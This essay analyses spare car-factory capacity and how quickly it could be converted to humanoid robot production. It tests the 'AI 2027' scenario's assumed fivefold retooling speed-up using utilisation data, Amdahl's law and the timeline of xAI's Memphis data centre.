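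Slow lines and mothballed plants cause more disagreement. If a car maker with few orders slows a line from 60 cars an hour to 45 and lets workers go, its capacity falls by a quarter if statisticians count the staff, but stays the same if they count the machines. Automotive Logistics (2026) quotes Henner Lehne of S&P Global Mobility as saying that Fiat's Mirafiori plant in Italy runs at 9 percent of its original capacity. If Fiat wrote off the lines it no longer uses, the plant could show high utilization without building more cars.

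In the table below, the American figure comes from FRED's *Capacity Utilization* (2026), a Federal Reserve data series. The official Chinese figure comes from 每经网's *2026年三季度全国规模以上工业产能利用率为73.1%* (2026). TechCentral's *China's car factories run cold as price war masks deep overcapacity* (2025) reports the lower Chinese figure, a count by the research firm Gasgoo.

| Region | Period | Utilisation | Measure of capacity |
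|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2025 | 54% | Maximum |
| Asia | 2025 | 52% | Maximum |
| China | July–September 2026 | 66.2% | Sustainable output, by value |
| China | 2024 | 49.5% | Vehicles the industry could make |
| Greater China, older foreign makers | 2020–25 average | 46% | Straight time |
| Europe | 2025 | 59% | Maximum |
| Europe, older makers | 2020–25 average | 68% | Straight time |
| Americas | 2025 | 60% | Maximum |
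| United States | January–March 2026 | 61.6% | Sustainable output |

Lehne puts world production in 2025 at about 93 million vehicles and capacity at 158 million. That is 59 percent of capacity, although he described it as "just above 50%". The regional figures from Waas and colleagues imply almost the same capacity but only 86 million vehicles built, partly because they leave out very small plants and countries such as Russia and Turkey.

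The choice of measure matters most in China. Using official data up to autumn 2024, Rhodium Group's *From Fast Lane to Gridlock* estimated that Chinese plants could make about 4 million more vehicles a year before reaching 80 percent utilization. Gasgoo's count implies about 17 million. The smallest makers pulled Gasgoo's average down, and they probably carry little weight in an official figure based on value. A count of factories may also include those of failed companies that have dropped out of the official survey.

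Capacity utilisation at Chinese car plants is still falling. The official rate for July to September was the lowest in ten quarters (财新网, *三季度工业产能利用率微升至73.1% 汽车制造业创10个季度以来最低*, 2026). Utilisation at German car makers' joint ventures in China fell below 50 percent in 2025 (Huang, *German joint ventures in China fall below 50% utilization as imports weaken*, 2026).

Car makers need some spare capacity for maintenance, launches and changes in demand, so Waas and colleagues measure excess capacity against 80 percent utilization instead of 100. Of the 40 million vehicles of excess capacity they find, 29 million are in Asia, 6 million in the Americas and 5 million in Europe. American makers of vehicles and parts used 63.9 percent of their capacity in November 2025, compared with a long-run average of 74.5 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization*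 (2025).

### Few of the plants are empty

Most of the idle capacity is in plants that still make cars. A plant running at 60 percent of capacity usually has fewer shifts or a slower line, rather than 40 percent of its floor standing empty. To empty a building, the owner has to move its models to another plant, which then needs new fixtures and has to go through a production launch for those models.

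Waas and colleagues say that Europe's excess capacity equals the output of more than 35 of its roughly 90 car plants. But they divide the excess by 150,000, the number of cars an average plant makes now, and an average plant could make far more. If car makers closed 35 plants and kept building the same number of cars, the remaining plants would have to run at over 90 percent of capacity. Bringing the average back to 80 percent would free about 24 plants.

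European car plants run at anywhere from 23 percent to more than 100 percent of capacity. A robot maker would look first at the least-used plants and at those whose owners have closed them or are running out of models to build there.

| Plant | Situation | What a robot maker would find |
|---|---|---|
| Mirafiori, Italy (Fiat) | 9% of original capacity | Space and workers, but still some car production |
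| Zwickau, Germany (Volkswagen) | 82%, heading for 40% within two years | Space later, unless a Chinese car maker takes it |
| Osnabrück, Germany (Volkswagen) | Car production planned until 2027 | Possible competition from arms makers |
| Brussels, Belgium (Audi) | Closed in February 2025 | No working car plant or current workforce |
| Luton, England (Stellantis) | Closed in March 2025 | Van production moved to another English plant |
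| Dresden, Germany (Volkswagen) | Stopped making cars in December 2025 | A small site intended for research |
| Lordstown, Ohio (formerly GM) | Sold in August 2025 | A new owner planning AI data-centre equipment |

Volkswagen's Zwickau plant is due to lose most of its electric models, and Lehne says the industry is debating whether to let Chinese companies use such plants. Ford's Louisville plant and GM's Orion plant have also stood idle, but both companies need them to build new trucks.

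Canada has probably lost more of its car plants permanently. It built 2.9 million vehicles in 2000 and 1.2 million in 2025, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *Canadian Light Vehicle Assembly drops in 2025*. The credit insurer Atradius says the industry's recovery there depends heavily on car makers restarting idled plants, so they may not want to sell them.

A plant whose tooling is already gone can suit a robot maker, because it saves about two months of clearing. Losing the workers matters more, since a company that buys a plant a year after it closed can't easily move experienced staff to the new line the way Tesla did. Old sites may also have solvents and oil in the ground, so a buyer would want to test the soil and settle who pays to clean it before digging foundations for new machines.

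The supply of spare plants may shrink before anyone wants them for robots. Waas and colleagues urge car makers to repurpose, sell or close plants. The Chinese car maker Geely plans to merge some of its own, according to *Geely Auto to curb excess capacity amid overhaul* (Ren, 2026).

### From cars to robots

Todd estimates how many robots car plants could make from the weight of the cars they produce. He multiplies 90 million cars a year by 1,500 kilograms each to get 135 billion kilograms, enough for about 1.7 billion robots at 80 kilograms each. He then assumes a "conversion efficiency" of 50 percent, which leaves 844 million robots, or 9.4 per car, and rounds up to about a billion. His car figure is still about right. MarkLines' *Global Top 10 OEMs Production Forecast (Q2 2026)* (2026) forecasts 92 million for 2026.

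Denain and Rivière compare floor space instead. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, so making 90 million cars a year takes roughly 900 million square feet. At 0.09 humanoids per square foot, the same space would produce 81 million robots a year. Denain and Rivière get 0.09 by assuming that Agility's 70,000-square-foot RoboFab will reach 60 percent of its target.

The estimate is much lower if it is based on RoboFab's present output. RoboFab makes 150 to 500 robots a year, or 0.002 to 0.007 per square foot. At that rate, all the world's car plants together would make 2 to 6 million robots a year.

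Tesla's Fremont line is another comparison, and the only one from an actual conversion. Tesla used to give the capacity of its Model S and Model X line as 100,000 cars a year. It designed the replacement line to make a million robots a year, or ten for each car, which is close to Todd's ratio. In August 2026, Tesla was making robots at a rate of 15,000 to 35,000 a year, or 0.15 to 0.35 for each car the old line could have built.

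| Method | Robots per car | If all 90 million cars became robots | Using only the 40 million idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont's design rate | 10 | 900 million | 400 million |
| Weight | 9.4 | 844 million | 375 million |
| Floor space, RoboFab at 60% of target | 0.9 | 81 million | 36 million |
| Fremont's August 2026 rate | 0.15–0.35 | 14–32 million | 6–14 million |
| Floor space, RoboFab's present output | 0.02–0.07 | 2–6 million | 0.9–3 million |

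### Why the answers differ so much

Todd's estimate is 130 to 440 times the estimate based on RoboFab's current output. Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about which part of making a robot is hard.

Weight is a poor guide because a robot has far more actuators, which drive its joints, per kilogram than a car. McKinsey counts 28 in a humanoid's body, excluding the hands, or one for every 3 kilograms of an 80-kilogram robot. An electric car has perhaps four comparable units, counting its drive motors and power steering, or one for every 375 kilograms. (It also has many small motors, but those that move windows, for example, need little precision.) Todd's 844 million robots would need about 24 billion body actuators a year, about 65 times as many as 90 million electric cars would use.

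The heavy parts of a car are also quick to make. A press can shape several kilograms of steel in three seconds, while the grinding for one roller screw takes about an hour and a quarter. Todd doubles his estimate of a robot's eventual price because the parts for fine movement may stay hard to make, but his estimate of output allows only a factor of two for all the difficulties of converting plants.

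Floor space is a better measure because it includes the room needed for machines, stored parts and tests. It may still underestimate output, since a robot is much smaller than a car. If a robot and the equipment around it need a fifth of the space a car needs, and the robot spends as long in the plant, the same floor can produce five robots for every car. If the robot spends five times as long there, perhaps because each one has to walk around for hours before it ships, the floor can produce only one robot for every car. The method probably leaves out most of the floor space needed to make joints, because other factories would make them.

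RoboFab is probably short of orders and Fremont is early in its ramp, so their current output is mainly a reason to be cautious about design rates. If Tesla reaches a million robots a year at Fremont, a ratio of ten robots per car is possible, and the floor-space estimate is about ten times too low.

### Are buildings scarce?

At 0.09 humanoids per square foot, the 12 million robots a year in *AI 2027* would need about 133 million square feet, even if all of them were humanoids. That is about a third of the roughly 400 million square feet that idle car capacity represents. Denain and Rivière think 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible by the end of 2030, and they calculate that 10 million would need 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

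In the scenario's slowdown ending, OpenBrain converts a tenth of the country's car factories, enough to build about 1.2 million cars a year. This might not have to reduce American car production. If the United States builds 12 million cars a year at 61.6 percent of capacity, it could build 3.6 million more before reaching 80 percent. CBT News gives a higher utilisation of 70 to 76 percent for 2024, which would leave room for only 0.6 to 1.7 million more. OpenBrain could probably get a tenth of the factories from spare capacity, but car makers would first have to move models out of some plants and into others.

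Factory space would run short only if factories kept making as few robots per square foot as RoboFab does now. At that rate, making 12 million robots a year would take 1.7 to 5.6 billion square feet, more than all the world's car plants have.

Workers could be harder to find than factory space. Denain and Rivière estimate, based on battery and car plants, that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with as many workers per square metre, those factories would need nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière point out that larger factories should need fewer people per robot, but a sevenfold improvement on RoboFab's plan is a lot to assume in the first years of a ramp-up.

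Parts limit production more than factory space does. Current reducer output would support about 500,000 humanoids a year, and a single plant the size of Tesla's in Texas could assemble them all at a rate of 0.09 robots per square foot per year. A second converted car plant would add very little until suppliers have more grinders and can make many more joints.

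## Could superintelligent planning shorten retooling?

Superintelligent planning could probably make retooling two or three times faster. *AI 2027* assumes a fivefold gain, which is possible only if at least four-fifths of the time is spent on work that planning can speed up. But most conversions also require months of machining, deliveries and trial runs.

### A manager on every phone

In *AI 2027*, almost a million superintelligences direct the conversion. They call workers on their phones and tell them which piece to install where. They also talk to every supplier and track the parts the workers will need next. They think faster than people and need fewer experiments to design a robot, because they have excellent simulations and data from the robot fleets that Tesla and others have built by 2027.

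Directing people in this way takes little new hardware. Even Lee, the most sceptical of the forecasters, accepts in his debate with Cotra that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces. He thinks this could happen a decade or more before robots can do everything people can, though he hopes people wouldn't tolerate it.

A superintelligent manager would have found plenty to fix in past launches. At the car plant that Levitt, List and Syverson studied, a few stations caused most of the defects. An AI watching every station could have identified the worst ones on the first day and had them changed that night. It might also have warned Ford that its frame supplier couldn't keep up with the aluminium truck. And it could have questioned whether the Model 3 needed its fibreglass mats before Tesla tried to automate their placement, since dropping an unnecessary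 step saves more time than speeding it up.

### Forethought's tenfold estimate

*The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for Forethought (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), estimates that AI direction could raise the physical output of human workers about tenfold, based on three factors that multiply to 12. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and say they are less confident in it than usual.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
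|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | Differences between workers in the same firm |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Differences between firms |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers moving to physical jobs |

The first factor comes from studies of how much workers' output varies. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. A worker three standard deviations above the mean, better than about 99.9 percent of colleagues, would produce 1.6 times the average, and a similar study implies 1.9 times. A factor of two therefore assumes that AI raises the average worker to slightly above the level of the best worker in 700. An AI could teach a slow fitter a better order of work, but some of the difference must come from strength, dexterity or years of practice.

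For firms, Davidson and Hadshar use only two standard deviations because AI can't quickly improve a firm's equipment. This gives 1.7 to 3.7 times the average. But the best firms are probably ahead partly because they have better workers, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the gain twice.

The third factor matters for a whole economy but matters little for one factory. A company as rich as OpenBrain could afford far more than twice the usual crew, but it would run out of room first, because only so many people can work around one press. Ford already had 1,500 people working around the clock when it rebuilt Dearborn.

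More output per worker also doesn't shorten a project by the same factor. A crew that pours twice as much concrete in a day still has to wait for it to harden. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this when they estimate how quickly robots could double in number. The first two factors would suggest a sixfold cut in the doubling time, but Davidson and Hadshar call that aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly, so they use a factor of two to four. A conversion might speed up slightly more, because it skips most of the building work.

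### How fast did Musk build the data centre?

*AI 2027* supports its fivefold guess by citing Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that Elon Musk had built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. Kokotajlo and colleagues take this claim with "a massive grain of salt" and say they would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

Musk's AI company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. Fortune (2024) reports that Musk wrote that the job took 122 days "from start to finish". Nvidia (2024) gives the same figure and adds that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

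Huang compared the 19 days with four years for an average data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk set up 100,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs in 19 days*. The four years include three years of planning, while the 19 days cover only the last stage, so the 77-fold ratio between them overstates Musk's speed. The better comparison is with 122 days, which is about a twelfth of four years and close to the tenth that *AI 2027* quotes. On Huang's figures, skipping the planning accounts for a factor of four in that speedup, and doing the remaining year's work in 122 days accounts for a factor of three.

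The 122 days leave out earlier preparation, though. They start in early May 2024, counting back from the weekend when the cluster came online. *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, published by SELC, an environmental law group that represents opponents of the project, describes months of closed-door talks before the announcement in June, so local officials had probably been negotiating with xAI for some time before May. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter article, counts from December 2023, when a company called Phoenix LLC bought the site, but that is too early if Phoenix was only the landlord.

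xAI also didn't have to put up a building. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* attributes the 122 days to the reuse of a closed Electrolux factory.

The biggest omission is electricity. Colossus first ran on temporary gas turbines, and its first phase was not fully operational on grid power until 1 May 2025, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). The newsletter says the substation was complete in August 2024, but the Chamber, the local business association, is the better source for when xAI could use it.

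| Date | Event | Days since the count began |
|---|---|---|
| Early May 2024 | The 122-day count begins | 0 |
| 5 June 2024 | Public announcement | About 34 |
| About 1 September 2024 | Cluster comes online | 122 |
| 1 May 2025 | First phase fully running on grid power | About 364 |
| 2 July 2025 | County permits 15 gas turbines | About 426 |

Huang also praised Musk for getting the site "energized, permitted" so quickly, according to PC Gamer, which points out that Musk is a big customer of his. *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that xAI ran as many as 35 turbines for months before the county issued a permit for 15. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency stated that even temporary turbines need permits. Part of the speed therefore came from starting before regulators had agreed, which doesn't require superintelligence.

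xAI's second Memphis site allows a fairer comparison, because it measures xAI against other companies that were also in a hurry. SemiAnalysis says that xAI built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15. That is 2.5 times as fast. Practice helped less than one might expect at the first site. xAI doubled Colossus in about 92 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*, only a quarter less than the first half had taken.

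Fitting out a data centre is also easier than starting a robot factory. xAI bought finished servers that Nvidia's suppliers were already making in bulk, so it didn't need dies or have to ramp up production of a new product. The closest equivalent in a retool is installing equipment after it arrives. Musk's record on the other stages is less impressive, since the Model 3 took almost a year to reach a production rate he had promised in five months.

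### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Programmers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. It applies equally well to a factory. If a share *p* of the time becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. The first term in the brackets is the time that doesn't change, and the second is what remains of the time that does. If the AI does its part instantly, the second term disappears and *S* is 1/(1 − *p*). For *S* to reach 5, *p* then has to be at least 0.8. If the AI makes its part only ten times as fast, *p* has to be about 0.89, and if only five times as fast, it has to speed up everything.

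The table applies the formula to a retool that now takes ten months.

| Share sped up (*p*) | Months left if twice as fast | Months left if ten times as fast | Months left if instant | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 1.25× |
| 0.4 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 1.7× |
| 0.6 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.5× |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 5× |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 10× |

Here *p* is a share of the critical path, not of labor hours. Engineers may spend thousands of hours on drawings while a grinder is on order, but finishing the drawings in a minute won't make the grinder arrive any sooner.

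Nobody has published a good estimate of *p* for a robot plant, but Nissan's "incompressible" 12 months between digital models and physical production gives a rough idea for new cars. At a company that takes 48 months to launch a model, everything else takes 36 months, so *p* is 0.75 and the largest possible gain is fourfold. At a Chinese company that takes 24 months, *p* is 0.5 and the largest gain is twofold. The faster a company already is, the less an AI can add. (Nissan's 12 months presumably include some planning too, so the true limits are a little higher.)

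It also makes sense to use a different speed-up for each kind of work, so the next table splits the ten months into four kinds. All of its numbers are assumptions.

| Kind of work | Examples | Months now | Speed-up | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Floor layout, robot programs, line software | 2 | 50× | 0.04 |
| Coordination | Approvals, late parts, gaps between crews | 2.5 | 5× | 0.5 |
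| Physical processing | Casting, hardening, grinding, shipping, curing concrete | 3 | 1.5× | 2 |
| Learning from trial runs | Die tryout, acceptance tests, line pilot | 2.5 | 2× | 1.25 |
| Total | | 10 | 2.6× | 3.8 |

Raising the first speed-up from 50-fold to a million-fold would save about one day. Even if thinking and coordination took no time, the retool would still last more than three months. Finishing in two months would require the physical work and trials, which now take 5.5 months, to go almost three times as fast. Whether a fivefold gain is realistic therefore depends mostly on how much faster metalwork, freight and testing can go.

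### What better tools have saved so far

The speed-ups that companies report from AI and simulation are much smaller than fivefold. AlixPartners' estimate of up to eight months off a five-year car programme implies a speed-up of up to 1.15 times, and the 30 percent of time that Audi said it saved by simulating its Mexican plant implies about 1.4 times. Neither figure is strong evidence, because AlixPartners sells advice to car makers and was describing a possible saving, while Audi was comparing its own launch with what it considered usual. A proper test would compare two similar launches, one with the tools and one without.

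These tools are also far weaker than a superintelligence, so their savings are a poor guide to the most time a superintelligence could save. Tesla's experience is more useful because the time spent on thinking can be separated from the time spent on the rest of the job. Writing the software instantly would have made Tesla's seven-month repair of its battery-module line at most 1.15 times as fast.

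A simulation can only reveal faults in what it includes. Tesla's suppliers delivered machines that didn't work as promised, and a simulation that assumed they would work would have missed the problem. A superintelligence would probably trust such promises less than Tesla did and insist on seeing the machines run before they shipped.

Good human management has sometimes done better than any of these tools. Ford planned to halve the usual changeover time at Dearborn, and its Kansas City line was then down for even less time. An AI could pass on every lesson from one plant to the next, which might bring the same saving to every plant after the first. But it couldn't repeat that saving at a company that already prepares as well as Ford did.

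### Is thinking the bottleneck?

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked together at Epoch AI, expect AI to bring explosive economic growth but doubt that better reasoning alone would cause it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Besiroglu said that a shortage of good reasoning isn't what holds the world back. New technology also needs complementary inventions in other industries, upgraded supply chains and customers. Erdil compared good reasoning without these to an army with excellent leadership and only 100 soldiers.

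Patel suggested that AIs could build a new Shenzhen of robot factories in the desert, similar to the special economic zones in *AI 2027*. Erdil found this more plausible than an explosion in software alone, but pointed out that the chip industry depends on materials from all over the world. He thought a self-sustaining zone could be much smaller than the whole economy but probably not as small as one city. The zones in *AI 2027* can import what they lack, so they are easier to build but have to wait for outside suppliers.

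Erdil and Besiroglu are just as critical of people who cite a "bottleneck" without saying which tasks AI can't speed up, what share of the economy those tasks make up, and how easily more of something else can replace them. They also point out that workers whose jobs AI takes over can move to the remaining tasks, so software engineers might end up doing physical work. In a retool, extra workers would help most with clearing the old line and assembling robots, and least with grinding, because grinding machines are scarcer than workers.

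### Trial runs in parallel

Physical tests take time no matter who plans them, but running many at once works well for finding rare faults. If a station completes a cycle every minute and jams once in 10,000 cycles, a single test station running non-stop takes about a week to show the fault. Ten identical stations take about 17 hours.

Cutting several versions of a die at once works less well when engineers have to find several correct values together. Suppose a simulation predicts a bend to within 1 degree either way, and the part has to be within 0.2 degrees. A toolmaker could cut five dies, each corrected by 0.4 degrees more than the last, and one of them would be right. With three independent bends, covering every combination takes 125 dies, which would cost $10 million at $80,000 each. Pressing a single part would reveal all three errors, so recutting one die is usually the better plan.

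A superintelligence would gain more from better predictions. If its simulation were accurate to 0.2 degrees, the first die would be good enough. That accuracy would require measuring the actual steel, but an AI with records from thousands of earlier dies might need only a few measurements.

Durability testing is the hardest to shorten, because running tests in parallel doesn't make any one joint wear out sooner. An AI could design the joint with a large safety margin and accept the extra weight, but if it shipped a million robots before the test was over, it would be relying on its simulation to be right about all of them.

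### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong, is in people's heads. Car plants have plenty of such knowledge too, including toolmakers' hand corrections and changes missing from old drawings.

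Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first argument is strongest for jobs that many people already do. Unlike the factories in Lee's example, a converted plant keeps its workers, so an AI could watch them through their phones and ask them questions.

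Neither reply helps much with a robot that nobody has mass-produced before. No worker yet knows which station will misalign the fingers, so the AI would have to rely on trial and error, which can go only as fast as the machines run. It could still learn far more from each trial than people do, and share what it learned with every other plant within seconds.

### Getting around the suppliers' queues

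If a machine supplier's order book is full, an AI can negotiate earlier delivery only by delaying another customer. It could also look for second-hand machines, and pay suppliers to expand before OpenBrain had bought any factories. But the most promising way to avoid the wait is to design a robot that doesn't need the scarce machine.

Erdil thinks this kind of substitution often works for materials. If a country ran out of aluminium, it could build aircraft from a worse metal and burn more fuel. A robot maker could similarly settle for wheels, simple grippers and heavier motors.

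*AI 2027* suggests that some of the new "robots" could be machine tools, such as metal printers orders of magnitude more precise than today's. Such a printer might make tiny gears without grinding. But manufacturers would first have to build and test the printers, and they would need precision parts to do so.

If a design avoids the queue for one scarce item, the project still has to wait for the next. In the earlier 46-week example, having every grinder in stock saved only two weeks. To save much time, a design has to avoid several scarce items at once. A superintelligence should be unusually good at finding such a design, since it could compare thousands of designs with every supplier's delivery dates.

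### Laws, owners and habits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. *AI as Normal Technology* divides the process into four stages: inventing AI methods, developing useful products, deciding to adopt them, and spreading them through society. The last stage may require companies to reorganize and countries to change their norms and laws. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan adds that each stage has its own speed limit, and that AI now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did for decades.

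His historical comparison is the electrification of factories. Many owners at first replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came after they rearranged their factories around many small motors. A car company might similarly have an AI take over scheduling but still hold all the same meetings.

*AI 2027* addresses this by having OpenBrain buy the factories and the government waive the usual rules. A new owner can reorganise a plant much faster than an industry reforms itself, but this helps less with the hundreds of suppliers that OpenBrain doesn't own. Erdil, too, considers regulation the strongest argument against explosive growth, and thinks it not unreasonable to put the chance of effective global restrictions at 10 to 20 percent. xAI's experience in Memphis suggests that a determined company can sometimes build first and settle with regulators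 later, though xAI now faces a lawsuit over the turbines for its second site.

### Robots that build robot factories

Robots could also speed up the physical work. They can work day and night, and each new one adds to the workforce that builds the next factory. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that a $100,000 humanoid doing the work of six ordinary labourers would earn back its price in about five months.

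They estimate that the first doubling of robot numbers would take roughly a year, though they also write more cautiously of "a few years". They don't conclude that the number would double every five months, because companies would then have to build new factories in weeks instead of one to two years. Building about 50 times as fast as today would be extremely expensive, if it were possible at all. The physicist Damon Binder reached a similar result using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Forethought reports that he found an economy with free labour would double about once a year.

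Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If the growth rate takes three doublings to double, the first takes a year, and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before, the three take about two and a half years. In *AI 2027*, the first factories are converted within five months, before the number of robots would have doubled once, so people would have to do most of that work.
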